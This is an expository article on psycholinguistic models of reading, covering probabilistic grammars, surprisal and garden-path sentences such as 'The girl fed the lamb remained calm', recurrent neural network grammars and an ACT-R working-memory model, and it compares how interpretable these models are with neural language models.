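# Cognitive models of language comprehension as interpretable alternatives to neural language models

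## What is a cognitive model of comprehension, and what makes one interpretable?

A cognitive model of language comprehension is an explicit account of the steps by which a person interprets a string of words. It must be precise enough to run as a program, or at least to work through on paper, and it must make predictions about people, most often about which words will slow them down. Most of these models are symbolic, meaning that their state at every moment consists of discrete, labelled pieces (words, categories such as noun and verb, phrases, rules) that anyone who knows the labels can read.

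Linguists and psychologists had such models decades before neural networks could produce fluent text. Kaplan (1971), in *Augmented Transition Networks as Psychological Models of Sentence Comprehension*, proposed a sentence-analysis program as a model of how people understand sentences, and showed how to write into it the perceptual strategies that experiments had suggested. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, took an algorithm from speech recognition and interpreted its output as word-by-word predictions of reading time. Neural language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, have since overtaken every hand-written grammar at prediction, but nobody has written down how they do it. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, therefore have two kinds of candidate model of the reader, hand-written grammars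 whose workings they can read and neural models that predict words better.

### One sentence, two structures

"The girl fed the lamb remained calm" is grammatical, though few people think so at first. It means that somebody fed the girl the lamb and she remained calm. Adding two words, as in "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", removes the difficulty. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) compares readers with language models on this pair and others like it.

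We need a grammar to say exactly what goes wrong. A grammar is a finite set of rules and word entries that determines which sentences are possible and what structure each one has. Crocker's *Mechanisms for Sentence Processing* introduces the idea with a grammar of eight rules and seventeen words. A smaller grammar in the same notation covers the example of the girl and the lamb. The arrow means "can consist of".

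```
S      →  NP VP       sentence: noun phrase + verb phrase
NP     →  Det N       the girl
NP     →  NP PartP    the girl + fed the lamb
PartP  →  Part NP     fed the lamb   (she received it)
VP     →  V NP        fed the lamb   (she gave it food)
VP     →  V Adj       remained calm

Det: the    N: girl, lamb    V: fed, remained
Part: fed   Adj: calm
```

"Fed" has two entries because its past tense and participle have the same form. Other verbs have different forms, such as "gave" in "the girl gave the lamb..." and "given" in "the girl given the lamb...", so readers can tell them apart. With "fed", only the rest of the sentence shows which one is meant.

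A parser is a procedure that uses a grammar to build the structure of a sentence, usually word by word, and each analysis that it builds, of a whole sentence or of its beginning, is a parse. The simplest parser in Crocker's chapter has two operations. "Shift" takes the next word and puts its category on a stack. "Reduce" looks at the top of the stack and, if the categories there match the right-hand side of a rule, replaces them with the category on the left. The parse succeeds if the words run out and a lone S remains. Here is the stack for the running example, with a reduction made whenever a rule allows one:

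| Words read so far | Stack if "fed" is a past tense | Stack if "fed" is a participle |
|---|---|---|
| The girl | NP | NP |
| The girl fed | NP V | NP Part |
| The girl fed the lamb | S | NP |
| The girl fed the lamb remained | S V | NP V |
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | S VP (stuck) | S (done) |

After "lamb" the past-tense column already holds a complete sentence, and no rule joins a complete sentence to a verb. Most readers have the same problem, because they take the girl to be doing the feeding, which leaves "remained" without a subject. Linguists call a grammatical sentence like this, whose beginning leads readers to an analysis that a later word rules out, a garden-path sentence. In the control sentence, "who was" rules out the past-tense reading of the verb before the reader reaches the lamb. Crocker's example, "The woman sent the letter was pleased", has the same structure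 as the garden-path sentence, and he notes that people typically cannot recover the right reading and judge the sentence ungrammatical unless the context helps.

A parser can handle "fed" in several ways, and each is a hypothesis about how people read. It can commit to one entry and, if that fails, backtrack to the point of choice. It can carry both parses forward and drop whichever one fails. It can also keep parses up to a fixed limit, called the beam width. If readers commit to one parse, their trouble at "remained" comes from reanalysis, which is the repair of the structure after the first analysis has failed. If they carry many, the trouble must have another source, such as the sudden loss of the parse they favoured.

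All of this assumes what Crocker calls the Competence Hypothesis, which holds that people use grammatical knowledge resembling the linguist's grammar, or at least arrive at equivalent structures. He points out that this may be false, and that people could be using much more specific knowledge, fitted to frequent expressions and even to some ungrammatical ones.

### From a model to a reading time

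Psycholinguists test such hypotheses mostly by timing readers. In self-paced reading, dashes hide the words of a sentence and the participant presses a key to reveal each one. The previous word turns back into dashes, and the computer records the time between key presses. The method is cheap and works over the internet with thousands of people. It is also a little unnatural, because readers cannot look back and, as Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) observe in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, the dashes show them from the start how long the sentence will be. Difficulty also tends to appear late. In the sentence about the girl and the lamb, Timkey and colleagues focus on the word after "remained", where the slowdown is largest.

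In eye tracking, the whole sentence stays on the screen while a camera follows the reader's gaze. The eyes rest on a word for roughly a quarter of a second, jump ahead, skip many short words and sometimes go back. Researchers can therefore separate the time a reader first spends on a word from rereading, which consists of backward movements and later time on earlier words. This is useful for studying garden-path sentences, because a reader who is revising their interpretation of a sentence's structure has good reason to go back.

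Neither a stack nor a parse comes in milliseconds. Every comparison between a model and a reader therefore needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption that ties some quantity in the model to something that researchers measure in people. One could count the parser's steps, or the times it backtracks. Hale proposed that the effort at a word reflects how much probability the parser takes away from analyses that the word has ruled out. This quantity turns out to equal the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

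surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 carries 3, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10. Because the scale is logarithmic, the difference in surprisal between two words depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Under surprisal theory, processing difficulty grows in proportion to surprisal. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, give the example that a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.01 should add as much difficulty as one from 0.0099 to 0.0001. In the theory's strong form, ambiguity, complicated syntax and word rarity slow readers only by making words less predictable.

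Surprisal is a single number that does not show which structures were considered. Zhou and colleagues compare "The dog chased the cat" with "The dog chased the table". The last word changes the structure in much the same way in both sentences, yet "table" is far more surprising than "cat". Some researchers see it as an advantage that surprisal can be computed without assumptions about structure. Others object that surprisal hides what a theory of garden paths should explain.

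### What a neural language model is

Calculating a word's surprisal requires its probability in context. Researchers can estimate some of these probabilities by asking people to guess the next word, but no realistic number of volunteers is enough to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. A grammar with a probability on each rule can make that distinction, and so can a neural language model, which is now the usual source of the probabilities.

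To train such a model, engineers start with a network whose millions or billions of numerical weights are random. They feed it a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Then they adjust all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. The procedure minimises the average surprisal of the text, the same quantity that psycholinguists compare with reading times.

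The trained model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. After "The girl fed the lamb", GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that reading researchers still use heavily, returns 50,257 of them. To produce a sentence, additional software picks a token from the list, appends it and runs the model again. If a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. The output contains no statement of who fed whom. Any syntactic information the network represents is implicit in its internal activity, and Timkey and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell which candidate interpretations the model represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe such networks as grown rather than built, unlike the products of ordinary engineering.

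### Three levels of explanation

Researchers can use a parser and a neural network to answer different questions about the same reader. The neuroscientist David Marr divided such questions into three levels. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that lead to a solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with birds, which all face the same aerodynamic problem in flying but differ by species in how they flap and soar.

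| Level | Grammar-based model of a reader | Neural language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem? | Find the structure and meaning of the sentence | Predict the next token |
| Algorithmic: by what steps? | Shift, reduce, backtrack; the modeller wrote them | Learned in training, largely unknown |
| Implementation: in what physical form? | Neurons, usually left open | Matrix multiplications on chips, known exactly |

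Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network and repeat every calculation exactly, yet still not know which algorithm the network implements. Researchers know the algorithm in a grammar-based model because someone wrote it, but they do not know whether human readers use the same one.

Some apparent rivals are also compatible because they make claims at different levels. According to Yoshida and colleagues, surprisal theory is a claim at the computational level, so it could be true of readers who commit to one parse and then repair it. Similarly, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that even if human thought runs on something like a neural network, symbolic descriptions can remain useful at the computational level, partly because the networks themselves learn by approximating symbolic systems such as language,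 code and mathematics. This argument supports keeping the grammar only as a description of the problem, and the claim that readers use a stack and backtrack would need separate evidence.

### Two senses of "interpretable", and four tests

People call a model interpretable for two different reasons. The small parser above is interpretable by construction because its parts were given meanings when it was built. For example, "NP" means noun phrase because the grammar defines it that way. A trained network can at best become interpretable after training, when an analyst examines its internal activity and assigns meanings to parts of it.

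*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsically interpretable models by whether their readable parts belong to the computation, so that changing those parts directly changes the output. After-the-fact methods often don't meet this standard. One common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that recovers some property, such as the subject of a verb, from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Intervening on the activity gives stronger evidence, but each intervention covers only a small piece, and the pieces are hard to combine into an account of the whole. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that models built for transparency have historically been too weak for complex language tasks.

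Calling a model "interpretable" means little without a way to check. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing definitions give no guidance to someone designing an interpretable model. It is more useful to ask whether one can name the model's intermediate states, trace a single output to its causes, change a part and predict the result, and say what would refute the model. These questions apply to both parsers and neural networks.

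The parser's states are easy to name. After "The girl fed the lamb", the stack holds either S or NP, which correspond to different readings of who was eating. A neural network's state at the same point is a long list of numbers at each of many layers, and a name for some pattern in it is a hypothesis that needs support. Following earlier philosophical work, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a pattern a representation only if it carries the information, the model uses it, and inserting the pattern where it does not belong can make the model err in the expected direction.

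Tracing an output means explaining why the model gave a particular word the value it did. Hale's toy grammar gives a high surprisal at the last word of "The horse raced past the barn fell", and he could attribute this to one improbable rule that had entered the parse five words earlier. A complete trace of a neural network's output would list every multiplication that produced it, which is exact but explains nothing to a human reader.

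We can try the third question on the parser by deleting the entry "Part: fed". The running example should then fail. Once the grammar has a rule for "who was", the control should fail too, because "who was fed" also needs the participle. "The girl fed the lamb" should still parse. We can predict all of this before running the parser. Timkey and colleagues wanted to make a comparable change to a language model by limiting how many parses it considers at once. GPT-2 has no such setting, so they used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words together with the steps of an explicit parse and let the experimenter set this limit, called the beam width.

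Readable models lose some of their advantage when it comes to refutation, because a model can do well on the other three questions and still be wrong about people. In its past-tense column, the little parser runs out of moves only after the last word, while readers slow down at "remained" and just after it, even in the longer versions that experimenters use, where the sentence goes on for several more words. This counts against the parser, though being able to see why is a point in its favour. But a modeller can respond by revising the grammar, the beam width or the linking hypothesis, and after enough revisions it is no longer clear what is being tested.

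Surprisal theory has a more serious version of the problem. Ordinary language models greatly underestimate how much garden-path sentences slow readers, which many researchers took as evidence against the theory. Yoshida and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on human reading times for such sentences, and its surprisals came much closer to the human slowdowns, even on held-out sentences. If another network can always correct the last one's failure, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory. The same method largely failed for a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory, so this flexibility may have limits. Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make the theory refutable. One is to restrict where the probabilities may come from, for instance to networks trained on about as much text as a person encounters. The other is to claim that readers actually hold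 the competing parses in mind, with those probabilities, and to look for them in the brain.

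## How does a probabilistic grammar predict which words are hard?

The shift-reduce parser finds both ways of reading "The girl fed the lamb", but it can't explain why readers favour the one that fails, because every rule in its grammar has equal weight. A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, which is the chance that a phrase of the type on the left takes the form on the right. The probabilities of all the rules for one type add up to 1. "Context-free" means that this chance depends only on the type of phrase, so a noun phrase is as likely to contain a participle phrase at the start of a sentence as at the end, whatever the surrounding words.

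Here is the grammar for the girl and the lamb again, with invented probabilities:

```
1.000  S      →  NP VP
0.991  NP     →  Det N
0.009  NP     →  NP PartP
1.000  PartP  →  Part NP
0.950  VP     →  V NP
0.050  VP     →  V Adj

Det: the 1.0     N: girl 0.5, lamb 0.5     V: fed 0.95, remained 0.05
Part: fed 1.0    Adj: calm 1.0
```

The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of all the rules and word entries in it. The complete sentence "The girl fed the lamb" has a probability of about 0.22. "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" has a probability of about 0.0000055, some 40,000 times lower, because it needs the rare participle rule, the rare verb and the rare adjective rule. If a sentence has several parses, its probability is the sum of theirs.

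Readers interpret a sentence before it ends, so a model of reading needs probabilities for unfinished sentences. The prefix probability of a string of words is the sum of the probabilities of all complete parses that begin with those words. There are usually infinitely many such parses. After "The girl fed the lamb", they fall into two groups. In the main-verb parse, "fed" is a past tense, and in the reduced-relative parse, it is a participle in a relative clause that lacks its "who was". Both groups contain the same nouns, and the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to 1 in each, so these factors don't affect the comparison. The remaining factors multiply to 0.991 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.894, for the main-verb parse and 0.009 for the reduced-relative parse. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01.

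### Adding up the parses

Hale's measure of effort, the probability that a word rules out, compares the prefix probability before the word with the one after it:

surprisal(word) = log₂ (prefix probability before the word / prefix probability after it)

The ratio is 1 divided by the word's probability in context, so this is the same surprisal as before, now computed from parses. At "remained" the calculation is short. The main-verb parse gives the word probability 0, since no rule puts a verb after a finished sentence. The reduced-relative parse still lacks its main verb and gives "remained" about 0.05. The word's probability is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, and its surprisal is log₂ 2000, about 11.0 bits. The grammar yields a value for every other word as well:

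| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 |
| girl | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| fed | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| lamb | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| remained | 0.0005 | 11.0 |
| calm | 0.05 | 4.3 |

The 4.3 bits at "calm" result from a flaw in the grammar. English speakers expect something like an adjective after "remained", but in this grammar the form of the verb phrase does not depend on the verb. A modeller can fix this by splitting V into two categories, though the grammar then has more rules and more probabilities to estimate.

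No one can sum the probabilities of infinitely many parses one at a time, so Hale adopted a speech-recognition algorithm that Andreas Stolcke published in 1995. It extends Jay Earley's parser, which keeps a chart of partly completed rules, each with a dot marking how far the parser has got. After "The girl" the chart contains "S → NP • VP" and "NP → NP • PartP". A prediction step adds every rule that could come next, such as "VP → • V NP" and "PartP → • Part NP". A scanning step reads "fed" and moves the dot past V in one rule and past Part in the other. When a dot reaches the end of a rule, a completion step moves the dot forward in any rule that needed that phrase next. Stolcke's algorithm also stores with each entry the summed probability of all the ways of reaching it, which gives the exact total without listing the parses.

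Hale's theory makes two strong assumptions about reading. The first is that readers are eager, meaning that they draw every consequence of a word as soon as it arrives. The theory therefore predicts that the whole slowdown occurs at "remained", although in experiments the slowdown is largest one word later. The second is that readers carry all parses at once, so the reader of a garden-path sentence has had the right parse all along and doesn't need to reanalyze the sentence.

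Hale estimated his own probabilities from text that linguists had already parsed. For "The horse raced past the barn fell", he counted rules in 500 sentences and found that a noun phrase with an attached verb phrase was about one-seventh as common as a plain determiner and noun. The resulting grammar gives "fell" a surprisal of 5.9 bits and no earlier word more than 1 bit. Hale then compared "The banker told about the buy-back resigned" with a control that adds "who was" after "banker". The surprisal of "resigned" is 6.7 bits in the short version and 5.9 in the control, so the grammar correctly predicts that the garden path is harder, but only by 0.8 bits. With a grammar of all the rules in the corpus, including 532 for noun phrases alone, "resigned" reaches 12.9 bits, but the harmless nouns "banker" and "buy-back" also reach 11.9 each because the vocabulary is large.

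The same method also applies to sentences that don't mislead readers. In the parsed text that Hale used, 87 per cent of relative clauses were of the type "the man who saw you" and 13 per cent were of the type "the man who you saw". Readers find the second type harder. In Hale's grammar, the word after "who" carries 0.2 bits in "who saw" and 4.5 bits in "who you". Of those 4.5 bits, 2.9 come from the rarity of the clause type and 1.6 from the choice of "you" among three noun phrases. Theories that attribute the difficulty to memory predict it at the verb instead.

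### Surprisal as a change of belief

Hale's measure predicts that a word is harder the greater the total probability of the parses it rules out. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) starts from the different idea that a reader spreads limited resources over the possible interpretations and has to redistribute them at each word. It arrives at the same measure.

In Levy's set-up a structure is a complete sentence together with its analysis. Before a word arrives, the reader has a probability distribution over all the structures that begin with the words so far. The word removes every structure that continues differently, and the survivors grow until they sum to 1 again. Levy measured the size of this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

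D(after ‖ before) = Σ P_after(T) × log₂ [P_after(T) / P_before(T)]

The sum runs over all surviving structures T. Their probabilities keep the same proportions to one another, so they all grow by the same factor, 1 divided by the probability of the new word, and the logarithm is the same in every term. Because the probabilities P_after(T) sum to 1, the sum equals that logarithm, which is the word's surprisal. In the running example, the structures that continue with "remained" had a total probability of 0.0005 and now have 1. Each structure's probability has grown by a factor of 2,000, and log₂ 2000 is 11.0 bits again.

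Levy used this to answer the objection that constantly predicting the next word would waste effort. A reader who keeps the interpretations up to date gets the predictions without extra work. Only one number in the theory has to be fitted to reading data, the delay that each bit causes. The grammars behind it may have thousands of probabilities, but these are all estimated from text.

Two assumptions of Levy's theory are weaker. The first is that larger changes in a set of probabilities take more work. Levy acknowledged that this need not be true, and the theory relies on the guess that probabilities correspond to levels of activation in the brain, which take more work to change by larger amounts. The second is that the reader keeps every parse, which is needed for the size of the change to equal surprisal exactly. Levy replied that in typical sentences a few parses hold nearly all the probability,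 so a reader who can keep only some of them would come close. This argument is weakest for garden-path sentences, where the parse that such a reader would drop turns out to be the right one.

### What the 11 bits consist of

Levy's structures include the words of the sentence. If we consider only the parses, the shift in belief is smaller. The probability of the reduced-relative parse rises from 0.01 to 1, a divergence of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The other 4.3 bits, log₂ (1/0.05), are the surprisal that "remained" would have had if the reader had known the right parse from the start. Vigly, in *The Cost of Information*, gives the general rule that surprisal equals the change in belief about the hidden interpretation plus the average surprisal of the word under the new belief. Neither part can be negative.

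| | "The girl fed the lamb remained" | "The girl who was fed the lamb remained" |
|---|---|---|
| Main-verb parse before "remained" | 0.99 | 0 |
| Reduced-relative parse before "remained" | 0.01 | 1 |
| Probability of "remained" | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 11.0 bits | 4.3 bits |
| From discarding the favoured parse | 6.6 bits | 0 |
| From the word itself | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |

(The parts of the first column are 6.64 and 4.32, which add up to 10.97.)

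A language model that gave "remained" a probability of one in 2,000 would give the same surprisal of 11.0 bits, but without the split between structure and word. If the control sentence continued with a rare verb of the same probability, as in "The girl who was fed the lamb yodelled", the surprisal of "yodelled" would also be 11.0 bits, with no change of structure. The grammar distinguishes the two cases because it stores the probabilities of parses separately from those of words. Researchers can estimate how much of a neural model's surprisal comes from the garden path by subtracting the surprisal in a control sentence, but this requires a control for every sentence and assumes that the two differ in nothing else.

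Vigly used spelling mistakes to test whether readers treat the two parts differently. In a toy calculation, a reader gives the meaning "language" a prior probability of 1/4 and then meets "langauge", a typo that has a probability of 1/8 given that meaning. The surprisal is 5 bits, but only 2 of them concern the meaning. In a self-paced reading experiment, typos in expected words slowed people relatively little, whereas language models gave typos high surprisal whether or not the intended word was expected. Equal amounts of surprisal therefore don't always slow readers equally. The experiment did not directly test syntax, but Zhou and colleagues have built a model that predicts garden-path difficulty from the change in belief about structure alone.

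### The order in which a parser builds structure

A grammar determines which parses exist but leaves open when a parser should build each phrase. The notes *Parsing Strategies* define three strategies by their order of construction. A top-down parser adds a phrase before any of its parts, a bottom-up parser adds it after all of them, and a left-corner parser adds it as soon as its first part is complete. For "The girl fed the lamb", in the main-verb reading, the phrases appear at these points:

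| Phrase | Top-down | Left-corner | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the sentence | before "The" | after "girl" | after "lamb" |
| NP, "The girl" | before "The" | after "The" | after "girl" |
| VP, "fed the lamb" | before "fed" | after "fed" | after "lamb" |
| NP, "the lamb" | before "the" | after "the" | after "lamb" |

A top-down parser must therefore choose whether the subject will contain a participle phrase before it reads the first word, or else carry both possibilities from the start. A left-corner parser faces that choice after "girl", when it must make the finished noun phrase either the subject of the sentence or the first part of a longer noun phrase. A bottom-up parser makes no such prediction. Timkey and colleagues left it out of their experiments because its partial parses of the running example do not distinguish the two readings until it reaches "remained". The shift-reduce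 parser of the previous section is bottom-up, and it kept the readings apart only because the grammar gave "fed" two labels.

The strategies also differ in how much unfinished structure they keep in memory. For "the girl's brother's lamb", a top-down parser opens three noun phrases, one inside the other, before the first word. For "The dog chased the lamb that followed the girl who sang", a bottom-up parser cannot finish the sentence, or any of the clauses inside it, until "sang". People have no special trouble with either pattern, but they do have trouble with clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, as in "The lamb that the girl that the dog chased fed remained calm". Researchers concluded that left-corner parsing fits people better than top-down or bottom-up parsing, because it uses little memory for the easy patterns and more for the hard one. Resnik re-examined this argument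 and found that the better fit comes less from left-corner prediction than from composition, the ability to join two incomplete phrases into one before either is finished.

Parsing strategy doesn't affect surprisal as long as the parser keeps every parse. The probabilities add up to the same total in any order, so Levy treats the choice of algorithm as irrelevant. Strategy does matter when a model counts steps or stored phrases. It also matters when the model can keep only a few parses, because a strategy that commits early may discard the right parse early.

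### Richer grammars

Hale chose context-free rules for their simplicity, while conceding that they cannot describe every construction in human languages. Other formalisms cover more constructions, and some allow different measures of difficulty.

Combinatory categorial grammar puts nearly all the information into the word entries and combines words through a few general operations. The verb "found" has the category (S\NP)/NP, so it combines with a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left to make a sentence. An operation called type-raising recasts the subject "the girl" as S/(S\NP), an expression that needs only a verb phrase on its right to become a sentence. Composition then joins it to "found" and gives "the girl found" the category S/NP, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on the right. In the grammar above, "the girl found" would not be a phrase. Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency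 to Compositionality*, stresses that such a fragment has a partial meaning as well as a category, here roughly "the x such that the girl found x", so interpretation can proceed word by word. This flexibility also allows several derivations for one sentence with one meaning, so counting derivations as rival interpretations gives too many. Researchers have used parsers of this type to model brain activity, which a later section covers.

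Minimalist grammars formalize the linguist Noam Chomsky's later work. They build sentences by merging pieces and by moving a piece to a new position. In "the girl who the dog chased", for example, "who" stands at the front of its clause but is understood as the object of "chased". Linguists often pair these grammars with a top-down parser and measure difficulty by how long the parser must hold a predicted piece of structure before filling it in. In "The girl remained calm", the parser predicts the main verb phrase together with the subject and holds it for two words. It holds it for five words in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" and for seven in the control, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm". On this measure alone the control should be harder, but readers find it easier. Memory-based measures were developed mainly to explain the difficulty of relative clauses and embedding,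 and they do not replace an account of ambiguity.

### A neural network that builds parses

In 2016 Chris Dyer and colleagues introduced the recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which keeps explicit phrases but replaces the table of rule probabilities with a neural network. At each step the network assigns probabilities to three kinds of action: opening a phrase of a certain type, adding the next word, and closing the phrase that is currently open. The chosen action changes the partial parse, and the network computes the next probabilities from the result. These are the top-down action sequences for the two parses of the running example:

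```
Main-verb parse            Reduced-relative parse

open S                     open S
open NP                    open NP
                           open NP
The, girl                  The, girl
close NP                   close NP
open VP                    open PartP
fed                        fed
open NP                    open NP
the, lamb                  the, lamb
                           close NP, PartP, NP
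                           open VP
                           remained
```

In an RNNG, the probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of its actions and words, much as in a context-free grammar, but each probability depends on the whole partial parse and all the words in it. The network can therefore learn to give adjectives a high probability after "remained" without anyone splitting a grammatical category. It is trained on parsed sentences. Timkey and colleagues used 100 million words of stories, subtitles, child-directed speech and Wikipedia articles, which an automatic parser had annotated. Anyone can inspect the phrases an RNNG builds, whose labels come from the annotation, but the reasons for its probabilities are not explicit.

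To get a word's surprisal from an RNNG, we again have to average over parses:

P(word | words so far) = Σ P(word | parse, words so far) × P(parse | words so far)

With a context-free grammar, the chart allows this sum to be computed exactly because different parses can share their parts. In an RNNG, the probabilities inside a phrase depend on everything before it, so the network has to score each parse separately, and there are soon too many to score. Beam search approximates the sum. The program extends every parse it holds by all plausible sequences of actions until each has added the next word, then keeps only the most probable results, up to the beam width. It waits until every parse has reached the same word because a parse that has opened more phrases has multiplied more probabilities and would otherwise be ranked too low.

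The beam width can change the prediction considerably. A neural network rarely gives any continuation a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the main-verb parse gives "remained" a probability of 0.0001. If the beam keeps both parses, the word has probability 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, about 0.0006, and a surprisal of 10.7 bits. With a beam width of 1, the parser has dropped the reduced-relative parse by "lamb", and the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits. A later section reports what Timkey and colleagues found when they varied the beam width. They also note that left-corner RNNGs need a much smaller beam than top-down ones to parse equally well, which fits with the left-corner strategy committing to structure later.

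### What surprisal cannot decide

Levy described surprisal as a "causal bottleneck" between structure and difficulty. A reader's grammar can affect predicted reading time only through the probabilities it assigns to words. Two grammars that assign the same probabilities therefore predict the same difficulty at every word, even if only one of them contains phrases.

This can happen with ordinary grammars. Levy compares a grammar that has one type of noun phrase with a grammar that separates animate from inanimate noun phrases. If animate nouns are equally common after verbs and elsewhere, both grammars give every word the same probability, and no amount of reading data could show through surprisal which one the reader uses. Similarly, some researchers found that a word's probability given only the previous word helps to predict eye movements, and took this to mean that readers keep track of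 word pairs. Levy pointed out that any grammar whose predictions are sensitive to the previous word would produce the same effect.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that surprisal's neutrality about how probabilities are computed is a weakness. They compared three small neural language models on sentence endings that people had supplied. The final probabilities from two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92, but provisional predictions taken from each layer showed that the two models had computed those probabilities differently. Pythia's early layers mostly predicted strings that are not words, while GPT-2 predicted mostly words throughout. A close fit between either model and human readers would therefore not show which model's process, if either, resembles what people do.

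This limit applies to surprisal rather than to grammars in general, since a grammar can supply other quantities. One is Zhou and colleagues' change in belief over parses. Another is entropy reduction, which Hale proposed after surprisal and which ties a word's difficulty to how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty about the whole analysis. If two parses have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the uncertainty about which is right is only 0.08 bits. "Remained" brings it to zero, so entropy reduction is only 0.08 bits at a word where discarding the favoured parse adds 6.6 bits of surprisal. (A full calculation would also include uncertainty about the rest of the sentence.) Grammars that give every word the same probability can differ on measures like these. Reading times could then help to choose between them, provided that there are independent grounds for the measure itself.

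## How does a model of working memory predict which words are hard?

Surprisal predicts difficulty in "the man who you saw" at "you", the first sign of the rarer kind of relative clause. But much of the delay in reading comes later, at the verb. In "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", readers have to connect "attacked" to the reporter, the person being attacked, and then connect "admitted" to the reporter as well. By then the noun is several words back. Memory-based models attribute the delay to retrieving the noun from working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it.

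### A parser built from memory retrievals

Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, built a parser like this in ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational). ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates the mind's basic memory and control systems and that researchers use to build models of particular tasks. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed it, and others have used it to model list learning, algebra and driving. Most of its default settings therefore come from experiments on tasks other than reading.

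ACT-R stores facts in declarative memory as chunks, which are small bundles of labelled features. For example, the chunk for "the reporter" records that it is a singular noun phrase. Skills are stored in procedural memory as if-then rules. Each rule takes 50 ms to run and can respond only to the contents of a few buffers, which hold one chunk each. The parser therefore usually has to retrieve an earlier phrase before it can attach anything to it.

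In Lewis and Vasishth's parser, the word entries are chunks and the grammar is a large set of rules. A typical word needs two rules and one retrieval. The first rule sets the retrieval cues, which are features that the right chunk should have. Cue-based retrieval then returns the chunk that fits best, and the second rule attaches the new word to it. The rules follow the left-corner strategy, and the parser pursues one parse at a time. If that parse fails, it has to retrieve an alternative that it set aside earlier. The parser has no stack and its memory doesn't record the order of past words, so it can tell two earlier phrases apart only by their features and by how active they are.

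### What a retrieval costs

Every chunk has an activation, a number that expresses how available it is. Three equations lead from activation to milliseconds:

```
A   =  ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)  +  W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …
Sⱼ  =  S − ln(number of chunks that match cue j)
T   =  F × e^−A
```

The first part of A reflects the chunk's history. Each t is the number of seconds since the parser created or retrieved the chunk, and d sets how fast the benefit of that use decays. The second part is support from the cues. Each cue that the chunk matches adds its weight W times the strength of its association with the chunk. The second equation lowers this strength when several chunks match the same cue, because they share its support. T is the retrieval time, and F converts activation into time.

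Lewis and Vasishth used a decay of 0.5 and a maximum association S of 1.5, both standard in earlier ACT-R work, and set F to 140 ms. The cue weights add up to 1, so two cues get 0.5 each. If "admitted" has two cues, one for the subject of the current clause and one for an animate noun, then "reporter" matches both, while "senator" matches only the second because it is the subject of a different clause.

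| Situation at "admitted" | From history | From cues | Activation | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reporter" last used 1 second ago, no competitor | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 31 ms |
| 1 second ago, "senator" shares a cue | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 44 ms |
| 4 seconds ago, no competitor | −0.69 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 62 ms |
| 4 seconds ago, "senator" shares a cue | −0.69 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 88 ms |

In the second row, two nouns match the cue for animacy, so its association falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − ln 2, or 0.81. Half of 0.81 plus half of 1.5 is 1.15, and 140 × e^−1.15 is about 44 ms. For a noun that the parser has used only once, these settings reduce the equations to a product:

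T = 31 ms × √(seconds since last use) × √(number of animate nouns)

Retrieval takes twice as long if the delay is four times as long, or if there are four animate nouns instead of one. We can also predict the effect of a change before running anything. In "The reporter that the scandal ruined admitted the error", the second noun is inanimate, so the retrieval time should fall from 44 ms back to 31 ms. Repeated use also shortens retrieval. If the parser used "reporter" both 4 seconds and 1 second ago, the retrieval takes 21 ms.

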